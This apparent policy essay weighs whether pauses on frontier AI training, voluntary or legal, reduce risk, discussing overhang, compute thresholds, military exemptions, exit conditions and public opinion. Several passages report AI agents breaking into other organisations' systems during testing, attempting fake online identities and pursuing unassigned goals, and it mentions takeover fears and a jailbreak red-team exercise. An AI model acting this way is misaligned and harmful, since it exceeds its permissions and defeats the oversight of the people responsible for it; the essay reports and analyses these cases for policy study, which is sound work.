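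Investors did not obviously punish the company either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. A major stock index added the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. But it fits poorly with the claim in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) that AI companies' financial backing will prevent them from slowing down. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic had signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in 11 months. Contracts of that size give the company a strong reason to resume training, and a year-long pause would strain them much more than a six-week one.

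### Why a legal pause could turn out differently

An 11-day pause is too short to cause most kinds of leakage. Researchers do not change employers because of it, and investors do not respond by financing a foreign data centre that will take years to build. Studies of the carbon schemes found leakage in companies' choices of where to invest, and it developed over several years. A law that stopped training for an unknown period could cause a similar slow movement of money and people, but the 2026 slowdowns were too short to show this effect.

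The companies also chose when to stop and could restart whenever they liked. OpenAI's rivals had little reason to change their plans for a pause that might end before they could take advantage of it. A pause required by statute would give rivals a more reliable opportunity to gain ground.

In another respect, a voluntary pause gives rivals a better chance to overtake than a law would. When OpenAI stopped, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI could all continue. A national pause would stop all five, leaving only developers abroad, who are further behind. So even if American companies overtook one another during voluntary pauses, that would not prove that China would overtake the United States during a legal one.

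### Anthropic's argument against pausing alone

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, whatever its competitors did. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require. Anthropic argues in the new policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. In that case, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to study the most advanced models.

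This is the general argument against a partial pause, applied to a single company. It holds only if the other companies are considerably less careful and the leader's absence does not slow them much. The second condition looks doubtful, because Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a leading company speeds up everyone else, they should slow down somewhat when it stops.

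Critics object that a promise that depends on what rivals do is nearly worthless. Tech Trenches described a later Anthropic pledge, to slow down only if every competitor did, as one "that never has to be kept", since some competitor would always refuse. The November delay does not depend on rivals, but Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough to resume. In a related complaint, the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but does not explain why he thinks the company would notice in time.

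Anthropic's actions in November conflict less with its February argument than they seem to. During a six-week delay, the company can continue its research, avoid falling far behind and remain able to study frontier models. It could not be sure of that during an open-ended pause. The argument is therefore strongest against long pauses by companies with small leads, and it gives little reason to avoid short ones.

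It is also an argument for legislation, because a law could hold a company's domestic rivals to the same rules. Amodei draws this conclusion in the November essay, where he asks Congress for speed limits on AI development. He still opposes a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. thezvi replies that the United States has a comfortable lead over China and other ways to restrain it, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

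### The call for pacing, and how rivals answered

Amodei (2026) had set out his case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought proposals to pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous AI. He changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because, in the Hugging Face attack, a large group of agents had pursued a goal that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned group could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent that time on alignment.

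The essay shares its central phrase with *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of AI companies. It proposes that:

- every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company follows its own rules;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way;
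- democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies should "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right, though the details needed work. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that followed Musk's version could keep developing new capabilities internally while appearing to have paused.

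On 30 November, hours after Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's main rival thus responded publicly to its restraint by proposing more restraint, the opposite of what a simple race model predicts. But proposals are easy to make, and both companies were also responding to the same incidents and to the prospect of a Democratic Congress.

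The promise about evaluators shows how a public commitment can weaken in practice. Anthropic has begun working with them, but thezvi reports that the companies have not given them fully employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, especially when the company calling for a slowdown is winning the race.

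Anthropic's other new measure is a two-week wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to research how to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Both waits are much shorter than the nine months in the model-lag rule, which Gan found could backfire if one country applied it alone. The two-week wait is also short compared with a lead of several months.

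Governments were less receptive to the September essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given the newspaper some grounds for suspicion. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he combined his call for a slowdown with support for restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

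### How closely do the followers follow?

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if the Chinese developers kept their pace. The AI Futures Project gives the leading country a somewhat shorter lead of four to eight months. Amodei also has an interest in a low estimate, since a narrow lead makes Anthropic's delay look more generous and strengthens his case for export controls.

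Other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best models of any kind. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed by about three months on average, using an index that combines many capability tests. That December the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. Both figures are now about a year old, and they are imperfect measures of China's position. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, but some developers elsewhere release their weights too, and a Chinese developer could keep its best model private.

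All of these comparisons rely mainly on released models. When Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, its rivals looked closer to the frontier than they were. A rival that trains its models for popular tests can also look closer than it would on unfamiliar work. The lags estimate how far ahead the leader is, not how long a rival would take to catch up.

Chip supply limits how quickly Chinese developers could exploit an American pause. They could redirect the chips they own to a larger training run within weeks, but could not double their stock on short notice. The H200 sales that the Trump administration approved in December 2025 loosen this limit. Amodei also wants to prevent model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. During a pause on training, rivals could still distil models already on sale, but they could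 not distil a new model that had been held back from release. Anthropic's hold on some newer models may therefore slow its followers more than its delay in pretraining does.

### Are the followers less careful?

The February argument assumes that companies willing to pause are the careful ones. The incidents of 2026 provide weak support for this. AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into other organisations' systems during testing. In cyber tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These counts show that a company known for caution can build a model that breaks the rules, but they don't measure which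 company is more careful, because a more capable model has more ways to misbehave.

The companies differed more in how they found and disclosed the problems. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three break-ins, and later a fourth. Google reported in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal inquired. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A developer that never searched its records would have had nothing to report, so a lack of similar disclosures is not evidence of safety.

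The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety practices, including risk assessment, current harms and planning for catastrophe. In its December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. The main gap was between the top three and the rest, and xAI and Meta, both American, scored about the same as the three Chinese companies. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, which may explain some of the low grades but not the ranking. The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly.

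Published policies can also make a company look more careful than it is. thezvi worries that xAI or Meta could satisfy a legal requirement for risk reports without taking them seriously, and notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for California's law and kept another as its main policy. A comparison of documents would miss such differences. None of the published comparisons measures how likely a company is to lose control of a model.

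The grades suggest that work which moved from Anthropic to xAI or DeepSeek would become more dangerous, but they do not show by how much. The difference may be modest if even the most careful developers are far from safe. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and says that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If the same work were three times as risky elsewhere, more than a third of the work that a pause stopped would have to reappear there before the total danger rose, ignoring the pause's other effects.

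## Can a pause with gaps make later progress faster or harder to see?

A pause can exempt some activities as well as some developers. If a law stops large training runs but lets companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms, those companies may advance unusually fast when the pause ends. If the law exempts military projects, or models used only inside a company, dangerous development may continue where outsiders cannot see it.

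### Compute that builds up during a pause

Suppose a company stops training larger models for 12 months but keeps adding chips. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so the company restarts with four times as much as it had. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the company's research restarts at twice its earlier speed.

The advantage shrinks as the company makes up lost time. Gan's formula implies that by the end of the fast period, the company progresses only about 35 percent faster than it would have at the same capability level without a pause. The whole period takes about 11 months after the restart instead of 18, so a 12-month pause delays the final milestone by only about five months. The second half of the capability scale, which accounts for three quarters of the danger, takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

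Every milestone still arrives later than it would have without the pause. An overhang does harm by leaving researchers and regulators less time with each generation of models before the next.

Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start of the fast period lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent, even if nobody learns anything about safety. The company waits while its model is still fairly harmless and later spends less time with dangerous ones. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the company then waits with a model that is already dangerous. But Gan assumes that the danger of training a stronger model depends on how much capability increases, not how quickly, so the analysis can't settle the argument about overhang. If fast jumps are more dangerous than slow ones, as people who worry about an overhang believe, even the early pause could raise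 the risk.

### Belrose's warning

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that any realistic pause would make catastrophe more likely. Researchers make AI safer by testing ideas and correcting what goes wrong. During a pause, they could test ideas only on older models. Afterwards, capability might jump so quickly that they had little time for corrections. She thought nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from such abrupt progress.

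Belrose expected governments to leave hardware out of a pause because the chips have many other uses. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, AI systems would be 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. Governments could lift the pause gradually, but she doubted that they would, because countries outside it would be catching up and the pressure to resume would grow.

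Her point about abrupt progress does not depend on when a pause begins, but her point about older models is weaker now. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, whereas a pause today would leave them with agents that have broken out of test environments, so they could directly study some of the behaviour they fear.

One critic called the pause a stop-gap until stronger international rules arrived. Belrose replied that calling it a stop-gap did not mean a global pause would follow, and asked whether it would be worse than no pause if a global one never came. She also opposes a global pause, because she fears that the power needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. Someone who doesn't share that fear could accept her argument about overhang and conclude that a pause should cover chips too.

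### Would companies keep buying chips?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2023 essay, replies that a pause would reduce demand for everything that drives AI progress. Chipmakers would invest less, and fewer people would enter the field. After the pause, companies would have to overcome these shortages, some one after another. The essay argues that safety researchers lose time to an overhang only if companies use it up within months, since the last stretch of development may take only a couple of years anyway.

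A commenter replied that after a three-year pause, a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute, algorithms would be 64 times as efficient, and companies would spend eight times as much on a training run, for a combined increase of more than 32,000 times. But at the rate Belrose cites, a dollar would buy only 2.3 times as much compute after three years. The commenter also assumes that the pause would not affect research or spending, which is the point in dispute.

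The table shows how much a company's spending affects its compute at restart, given as a multiple of what it had when it stopped. The figures in brackets are the resulting research speeds under the square-root rule. In the last column, the company keeps its budget constant and gains only from better chips.

| Length of pause | Compute doubles every 6 months | Compute doubles every 12 months | Better chips only |
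|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 (2) | 2 (1.4) | 1.3 (1.15) |
| 24 months | 16 (4) | 4 (2) | 1.7 (1.3) |
| 36 months | 64 (8) | 8 (2.8) | 2.3 (1.5) |

Spending on compute would probably continue through a short pause, because companies would still need chips to serve customers and have already signed very large computing contracts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of one unit of training compute to four of inference. If that ratio is typical, a halt to training would directly remove only a fifth of the demand for compute.

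Investors would have time to lose interest during a longer pause, because much of what they are paying for is future models. A short pause would therefore very likely leave an overhang, though a small one. A long pause could leave a large overhang, but investors would have more reason to stop funding it. The worst design may be a short pause that Congress keeps extending at the last minute, because investors would always expect it to end soon and keep building.

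AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that a company resuming after a pause would grow faster than it did before, but not fast enough to catch up fully to where it would have been. Gan's company fits that description, as it recovers about seven of the 12 months it lost.

Other technologies offer little evidence that progress rebounds dramatically after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by a sharp recovery as better inputs became available. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted progress in 1939, and engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose rapidly for two years without quite returning to the old trend.

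This is moderately good evidence that overhangs are uncommon. However, few of the technologies had an outside interruption, so most of the graphs didn't test the idea. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog objected that progress in most technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

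### What a compute threshold does not count

A pause on training usually needs a compute threshold, but companies can improve AI in several ways that a threshold does not count. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tested how well training compute predicts capability. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Within each of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the models shared the same algorithms, and time horizons rose fairly regularly with compute. A threshold therefore works reasonably well for comparing models built with the same methods.

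A pause that lets algorithmic research continue works much less well over time. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make a given amount of compute about 3.5 times as effective every year. If a 12-month pause restricted neither chips nor algorithms, a company that ended it with four times as much compute could train as if it had 14 times as much. If the pause also stopped algorithmic research, the increase would be fourfold.

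Barnett points out that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that dangerous training could eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough for such training, compute rules would stop working. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, whose prohibitions start at between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. By the estimates Barnett cites, better algorithms would make up that thousandfold difference in 20 months to just over six years. A limit of 10^24 would then allow models as capable as those a limit of 10^27 allows today.

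Developers can also train an existing model further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* caps post-training separately at 10^23 operations, a tenth of its limit for training as a whole.

A model can also perform better without further training if its user gives it more compute for each question (inference compute), for example to try several solutions and compare them. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing threshold rules and finds that none of them imposes duties on this use of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. But a regulator cannot know before training how much compute users will later give a model, so this measure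 loses one of the main advantages of a threshold.

These gaps also make progress harder to follow. Under a cap, the largest training run stays the same size while models keep improving, so each year the public learns less about progress from that size. Regulators can still use a threshold to decide which models to examine. *Beyond Training* cites researchers who accept thresholds if regulators also test what models can do and monitor them after release.

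### Stopping construction instead of training

The data centre moratorium has the opposite gap, since training could continue in existing buildings. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a construction halt would still slow AI considerably. Companies need compute both to train AI systems and to run the experiments that improve algorithms, so in the model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. On that forecast, an AI system with a 50% success rate on month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

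The forecast assumes that compute, rather than the supply of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out AI greatly speeding up its own development through software alone. METR's finding that AI was already accelerating Anthropic's work in 2026 makes the assumption look doubtful. If it is wrong, a construction halt would slow progress less than the forecast implies.

Companies could also move chips from serving customers to training. If training uses one chip in five, moving the rest would multiply training compute by five, which is more than a year of growth at the recent rate. No company would give up all its customers, but even a partial shift would delay the effect of the halt.

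After a construction halt, progress would recover gradually. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months. After a training halt, chips installed during the halt would already be running. Companies might stockpile chips and prepare sites during a construction halt, which would narrow the difference.

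A halt on data centre construction is a poor response to an immediate danger, because existing data centres may be enough to produce it, but it is useful alongside a training pause. Limiting the growth of compute while training stops would directly reduce the overhang. However, customers and safety researchers would have to compete for a fixed supply of chips.

### Military exemptions and secret work

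A government that pauses its companies may be reluctant to pause its armed forces. Negotiators could add a defence exemption to win votes from members of Congress who worry about China, and the military could then hire engineers and rent chips that the pause had left idle. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2026 that such an exemption would shift emphasis towards destructive uses, reduce democratic oversight and perhaps make safety work less competent. It might also help a small group seize power.

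An exemption for internal work would make progress harder to see. Outsiders learn what AI can do mainly by using released models. If companies kept training models but released none, public estimates of AI capabilities would stay the same while the models improved. The next release would then look like a sudden jump even if development had been steady, and governments would have had no chance to prepare for the stages in between.

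Foreign governments would face the same uncertainty and might assume the worst. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that the risk grows with the length of the pause because, as compute accumulates, a country has less time to respond to a rival's secret project.

Belrose also expected illegal laboratories to appear and to be less concerned about safety than legal ones. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* replies that similar fears about research moving elsewhere have not come true for other regulated technologies. That reply is more convincing for companies than for states, because a company has customers, investors and executives who could go to prison, while a state project can have official protection. Finke notes that Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted to a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no routine inspections.

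For now, foreign intelligence services have a fair chance of finding a secret AI project that needs tens of thousands of chips, because it also needs a large building and a great deal of electricity. They may not learn what the chips are doing, though, and better algorithms will make such projects smaller and easier to hide. Congress could reduce the danger at home by applying the same limits to military projects and giving inspectors with security clearances access to them. This would not reassure China, but it would keep a pause on companies from moving their work to the Pentagon.

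### Bostrom's list and a reply

The military exemption is one entry in a long list that Bostrom gives of ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. The others fall roughly into these groups:

- **Timing.** The pause comes too early and people lose patience with the idea, or it becomes permanent and the benefits of advanced AI never arrive.
- **Enforcement.** Paperwork replaces real safety work, or governments build a system of control that pushes society towards totalitarianism.
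- **Rivalry.** Development moves underground or to less cooperative countries. Parties to an agreement cheat or accuse each other of cheating, and the campaign itself draws attention to AI's strategic value.
- **Politics and the economy.** Warnings go unheeded, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave them lose credibility. Some activists turn to violence, the industry closes ranks against safety researchers, or a recession makes people more hostile to one another.
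- **Technology.** Chips and algorithms improve until the pause ends in an explosive advance, or until dangerous models run on consumer hardware. Meanwhile, people remain exposed to dangers that better AI might have reduced.

Bostrom calls these possibilities plausible but gives no probabilities. He also counts the deaths that advanced AI might prevent as a harm of delay, so he is less favourable to long pauses than someone who considers only catastrophe. He sees value, though, in a short pause once a very capable system exists and researchers can test it. The version he finds relatively attractive is close to Alexander's surgical pause, which ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

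A critic replied online that weak rules, cheating, relocation and military exemptions all describe a failed pause and are not reasons to speed up. The critic added that a successful pause would also stop progress in compute and algorithms and would last until there was agreement on safety, so it would leave no overhang.

This reply is right that showing a pause could fail does not show that an unrestricted race would be safer, and that AI could become secret and military without any pause. But it defines a successful pause as one without these gaps, and a legislator voting on a compromise needs to know what happens when some of them remain. Bostrom's list is more useful for drafting a pause bill than for deciding whether to have one, because several of the dangers on it depend on terms that legislators can change, including how the pause ends.

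### What should be true before work restarts?

Finke's paper of July 2026 examines how an international limit on training compute should end. None of the eight arms control and environmental agreements it surveys names the conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a single country may leave. Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit, including these:

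| Condition | Accuracy as a sign that the danger has fallen | Ease of verification | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | High |
| Existing AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Low |
| Countries create a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and public preparations make enough progress | High | Medium | Low |

A fixed date is the easiest condition for lifting the limit to agree on, but the worst for overhang, since developers know when to have their chips ready. The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems generous, because today's models could behave well while the next generation does not. Finke also notes that someone who wanted the limit to stay could cause incidents on purpose.

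Progress on safety is the most relevant condition, but one of Finke's examples shows how hard it is to measure. Researchers had testers spend 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A regulator who relied on the first result would have restarted development too soon.

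Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the countries could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is based on how quickly an outsider might build a frontier data centre.

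The main weakness of this plan is that disagreement could end the limit when the overhang was largest. If compute doubled only once a year, companies would have 32 times as much after five years, and research would restart more than five times as fast under Gan's square-root rule. Raising the limit in steps, as Finke envisages, would help. After a 12-month pause that left companies with four times as much compute, regulators could let the limit on training runs double every three months. If available compute kept doubling every six months, the limit would catch up in a year. Regulators could test models at each step and stop raising the limit if the results were bad, provided the law gave them that power.

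The Sanders and Casar bill sets a different kind of condition, a fully staffed department with clear rules. Meeting it would show that the regulator was ready, but not that anyone knew how to control the next models. The department would have to judge that itself each time a company applied for a charter, and the sponsors' summaries don't describe any requirement for it to limit how much larger the first new training runs could be.

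## Does a weak law make a stronger one more or less likely?

A weak AI law could persuade people that the government has dealt with the danger, so they stop asking for more, an effect social scientists call crowding out. The law could instead create an agency and give companies a stake in the rules, which would make it easier for legislators to strengthen those rules later. Several experiments have found crowding out, but they measured opinions over a few minutes, whereas laws that grew stronger often took decades to do so.

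### Crowding out in experiments

In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on whether a mild policy reduces support for a stronger one. In most of them, the strong policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton, and the mild one was a "nudge" under which electricity companies would enrol customers in renewable energy plans unless they opted out. In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online read about both policies and imagined themselves as policymakers. Half could enact the tax or do nothing. The other half could enact the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 15 percentage points lower in the second group, even though they could choose both.

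| Respondents | Strong measure | Support when the mild measure was unavailable or came second | Support when the mild measure was available or came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online | Carbon tax | 72% | 63% |
| 402 online | Carbon tax, described as costly | 45% | 26% |
| 400 online | Carbon tax, described as costly, with an unrelated nudge on pensions | 44% | 44% |
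| 409 online | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| 401 online | Higher social security contributions and benefits | 59% | 41% |
| 321 public policy graduates | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% |

The drop in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. In the fourth row, a mild measure on a different problem had no effect, which shows that people were not simply reluctant to enact two policies at once. The graduates reacted much like everyone else, although more than half of them had held jobs that influenced public policy.

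Crowding out happened in only one direction. About 86 percent of the online respondents supported the energy nudge whether they considered it before or after the tax.

In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70 percent when people considered it first and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. Support was 72 percent among people who saw the nudge first but also learned how little it would reduce emissions. Telling people that revenue from the tax could lower other taxes worked equally well, and neither message reduced support for the nudge. So a weak pause need not displace a stronger law if voters understand how little it does, but politicians rarely publicize the limits of a law they have just passed.

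Voluntary promises by companies can have a similar effect. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which modest environmental programmes by companies made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The promises that six AI companies made to the White House in September 2026 covered most of the leading American developers, so they may reduce demand for a pause more than a weak pause law would.

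The evidence is mixed. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that when companies announced changes such as switching to cage-free eggs, public support for a law requiring the same change could rise, depending on people's political views. This is compatible with the result from Malhotra and colleagues, because they asked about rules stricter than the companies' own. Anthropic's six-week delay might likewise increase support for a law requiring short delays from everyone, while reducing support for a long pause.

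Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) report the clearest contrary result in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*. They showed 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students ten climate measures each, either mostly lifestyle changes or mostly government policies. In a second experiment, about 625 Australian adults saw only one kind or took a science quiz instead. People who saw mostly or only lifestyle changes supported government policies just as strongly as the others did.

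But these participants rated policies one at a time and never chose which to enact. The American experiments offered a mild policy as an alternative, which is closer to the choice a legislator faces. A government nudge also resembles a weak law more than a lifestyle change does. Ghasemi and colleagues cite several other studies that found no crowding out. In one, remembering past environmental actions reduced support for a carbon tax at first, but raised it once people considered how those actions fitted their values. Crowding out is therefore a real risk for a weak AI law, particularly if its sponsors present it as a substitute for a pause, but it is far from inevitable.

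### How weak laws became stronger

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that new policies create new politics. Researchers now call this policy feedback. A law changes who has money, expertise and a reason to organise, and those people affect the next law. Policy sequencing is the deliberate use of this process. Michael Pahle and colleagues argued in 2018 that early climate measures can remove obstacles to stricter ones by making clean technology cheaper, creating industries that benefit and strengthening the agencies that enforce the rules.

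California's climate law of 2006 is an example. It relied on the state's Air Resources Board, which had decades of experience regulating pollution. In 2010 oil companies financed a ballot measure to suspend the law until unemployment had stayed at or below 5.5 percent for a year. Investors in clean technology helped pay for the opposing campaign, and about 62 percent of voters rejected the measure. In 2016 the legislature set a stricter target for 2030.

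American drug law grew stronger mainly after disasters. Congress replaced a weak 1906 law with a stronger one in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The 1938 law let Frances Kelsey delay thalidomide. In 1962 a committee weakened Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten the law again, but news of the thalidomide injuries revived it, and within months Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Congress could act so quickly because it already had a bill to amend and an agency to give the new powers to.

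Other laws stayed weak. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let tens of thousands of existing chemicals remain on the market without a safety review. The Environmental Protection Agency spent years preparing a ban on asbestos, and in 1991 a court overturned most of it. Congress did not substantially strengthen the act until 2016. By then several states had restricted chemicals themselves, and manufacturers wanted uniform national rules. For 40 years, having an agency in place was not enough to get the law strengthened, and the states' freedom to go further helped change that. A weak AI law that preempted stricter state rules would remove one of the main pressures to improve it.

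Researchers tend to choose laws with an interesting later history, so their cases probably make strengthening look more common than it is. These cases are more useful for identifying what helped weak laws become stronger than for estimating how often they do.

By this standard, some of the AI laws of 2025 and 2026 have better prospects than others. New York's new office can make rules and has a steady income from fees. Illinois requires annual audits, so auditing firms will have a financial reason to defend the law, although they will also want to please the developers who hire them. California's SB 53 directs reports to an existing emergency office and creates no industry that depends on the law.

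A law that only stopped training would leave even less behind. It would have powerful opponents from the first day, while its main beneficiaries, the people spared a catastrophe, would never know they had benefited. The Sanders and Casar bill would at least create a department. Companies that obtained charters from it might then defend the system because it kept out competitors, which could help the law survive without making AI any safer.

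Climate policy also had the advantage that stricter rules cost less as solar panels became cheaper. A pause becomes more expensive to maintain as the AI it prevents becomes more valuable and unused chips accumulate. Inspections could become cheaper with practice, though, so starting with weak rules and strengthening them later is more promising for verification than for the halt itself.

### What the polls do not ask

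Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but few want it to stop. In an October 2026 Associated Press-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The questions were about speed and priorities, so someone could choose "too fast" and still oppose any law.

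A September poll of 2,051 adults found that very few wanted AI stopped completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). More people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A global pause might satisfy both wishes, but a pause in the United States alone would force people to choose between them. Many people who want AI to slow down may therefore oppose the kind of pause that Congress can pass.

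Wording makes a large difference to poll results. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) cites a poll in which 77 percent said companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress. The only other option was to move quickly and accept mistakes, which few people would choose for any product.

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules, commissioned two surveys in 2023. In August, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In September, 63 percent said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that a majority in that survey also rejected all five versions of the argument that America should build superintelligence before China. The CBS result three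 years later looks very different, but it concerned AI in general, not superintelligence, so it does not show that opinion has changed.

None of these polls asked people to choose between a weak AI law and a strong one, so they can't show whether the weak law would crowd out the strong one. A pollster could test this cheaply by copying the carbon tax experiment. Half the respondents would choose between a pause on training and no new law, while the other half would choose a pause, compulsory audits, both, or neither. If support for the pause was much lower in the second group, advocates would have good reason to worry that an audit law would weaken support for a pause. The pollster could then tell some respondents what audits cannot prevent and see whether support for the pause recovered.

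### Leicht's case against campaigning for a pause

*Press Play To Continue* (Anton Leicht, 2026), written a week after Sanders introduced the data centre moratorium, argues that even people who care only about catastrophe should oppose campaigns for a pause. Leicht thinks AI is developing under unusually good conditions: scarce hardware limits sudden jumps, several private companies compete for the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He argues that a disruption might permanently end these advantages.

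His political argument begins with the coalition behind a pause, which unites the populist left and the populist right. Policies with such support have seldom passed, because moderate legislators distrust them. A moderate who wants to look friendly to technology can also condemn the moratorium without political risk and get credit for being reasonable.

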